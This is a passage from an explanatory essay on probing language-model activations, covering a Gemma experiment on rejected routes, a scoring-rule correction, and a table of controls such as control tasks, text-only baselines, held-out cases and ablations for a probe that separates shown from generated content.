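Gemma may still have represented the rejected route. The uncertainty range, 48.0 to 55.7%, allows for a small effect, and Sion estimates that a new test with about 600 sets of problems would detect a two-point effect only about 35% of the time. The probe also used only one position and could detect only certain simple relationships. When the changed rules came before the labels, so that the labels' activations could differ too, accuracy rose to 70.3%. Some information about the rejected route was decodable in that arrangement, but it apparently depended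 on the combination of the labels and the later activations.

The result doesn't contradict Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' finding either. Their unused path was another correct answer, they had trained their models on the task, and their code covered the whole prompt. A model may be less likely to represent a route it has evaluated as worse.

Sion also had to correct the scoring rule, which originally compared how often a probe got both problems in a pair right with 25%, the chance level for independent guesses. The correct answers to the two problems are opposite, so a probe that always gives opposite answers, without knowing which is which, gets both right half the time and both wrong the other half. In simulations, such a probe passed every time under the original rule. Sion noticed this before recording the data and scored each problem separately against 50%.

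### Controls for a source probe

A probe that is supposed to tell shown content from generated content faces the same problems, and each needs its own control.

| Control | What it tests | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only baseline | Whether the words alone give the answer away | Sion's program with seven text features |
| Control task | Whether the probe can learn arbitrary labels | Random labels in place of the real ones |
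| Held-out conditions | Whether the probe relies on a cue that happens to go with the label | Kim and Lee's words whose spelling misleads |
| Positive control | Whether the probe could detect the content if it were there | Sion's states on the chosen route |
| Removal or replacement | Whether the model uses what the probe reads | Ma and Rui's replacements at the line break |

The text-only baseline should be as strong as possible. An ideal reader of the text could always match the probe, so the comparison makes sense only with a baseline of limited ability, but that baseline can easily be too weak. In Sion's second experiment, a baseline with the same number of parameters as the probe got 40.3% of pairs right, while a different, linear baseline got 57.1%.

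Control tasks come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, which only the probe itself can learn, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. Barez and colleagues give the formula as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe is 85% accurate for upcoming words and 80% accurate for random labels, its selectivity (the difference between the two) is only 5 points, and most of its success may come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech. But high selectivity doesn't rule out breadcrumbs, because a clue in the activations, such as "breakfast", can help a probe predict the upcoming word without helping it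 predict a random label.

The random labels should also match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it. A source probe for the dot experiment would need a similar control, because the imagined steps always came after the visible ones.

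Kim and Lee's test with held-out words is a good template for the third control. Spelling usually reveals whether a word starts with a vowel sound, so they trained their classifier on words like "apple" and "banana" and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". Across the three models, it got 129 of 132 exceptions right. In a test of whether content was shown or generated, the exceptions would be cases where the usual cues are misleading, such as faint shown content or vivid generated content.

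Removing or replacing the decoded content tests whether the model uses it. Accurate decoding alone doesn't show this, because probes can decode properties that the model didn't need for its task, as in work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy that Sion cites. If several directions carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. Kim and Lee checked for such redundancy by deleting their sound direction and training a new classifier, which did no better than chance.

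A model's use of some content doesn't show where that content came from, because models use both what they were shown and what they generate. The line-break result in Gemma passes the replacement test, but it can't show whether the content is a copied sound or a chosen word. A source probe therefore also needs test cases where the content doesn't appear in the prompt, as with "rabbit".

### Training on unpredictable content

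Robinson and colleagues' EEG decoders avoid part of this problem because they learned from dots in random order, where earlier dots gave no cue to the next one. A probe in the style of *Future Lens* learns from ordinary text, with the upcoming word as the label, so it can use anything that tends to come before that word. If an EEG decoder detects position 3 before the tone, the person's brain probably supplied the step from 2 to 3, unless the signal is left over from a neighbouring position.

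In a language-model version, a researcher could train a probe on lists of unrelated words to detect "orange" as the model reads it, then apply the probe without retraining at "peeled" in "For breakfast she peeled". Since the lists don't link breakfast or peeling to oranges, the probe couldn't have learned to predict "orange" from those clues. It might still respond at "peeled" because the activations there resemble those for "orange", so the researcher should compare sentences with the same clues but a different likely next word, such as one where an earlier sentence says she eats only bananas.

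This design doesn't show whether the model uses the anticipated word. Testing that would still require an intervention. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the model might represent anticipated words differently from words it has just read, as V-JEPA 2 represented hidden balls differently from visible ones.
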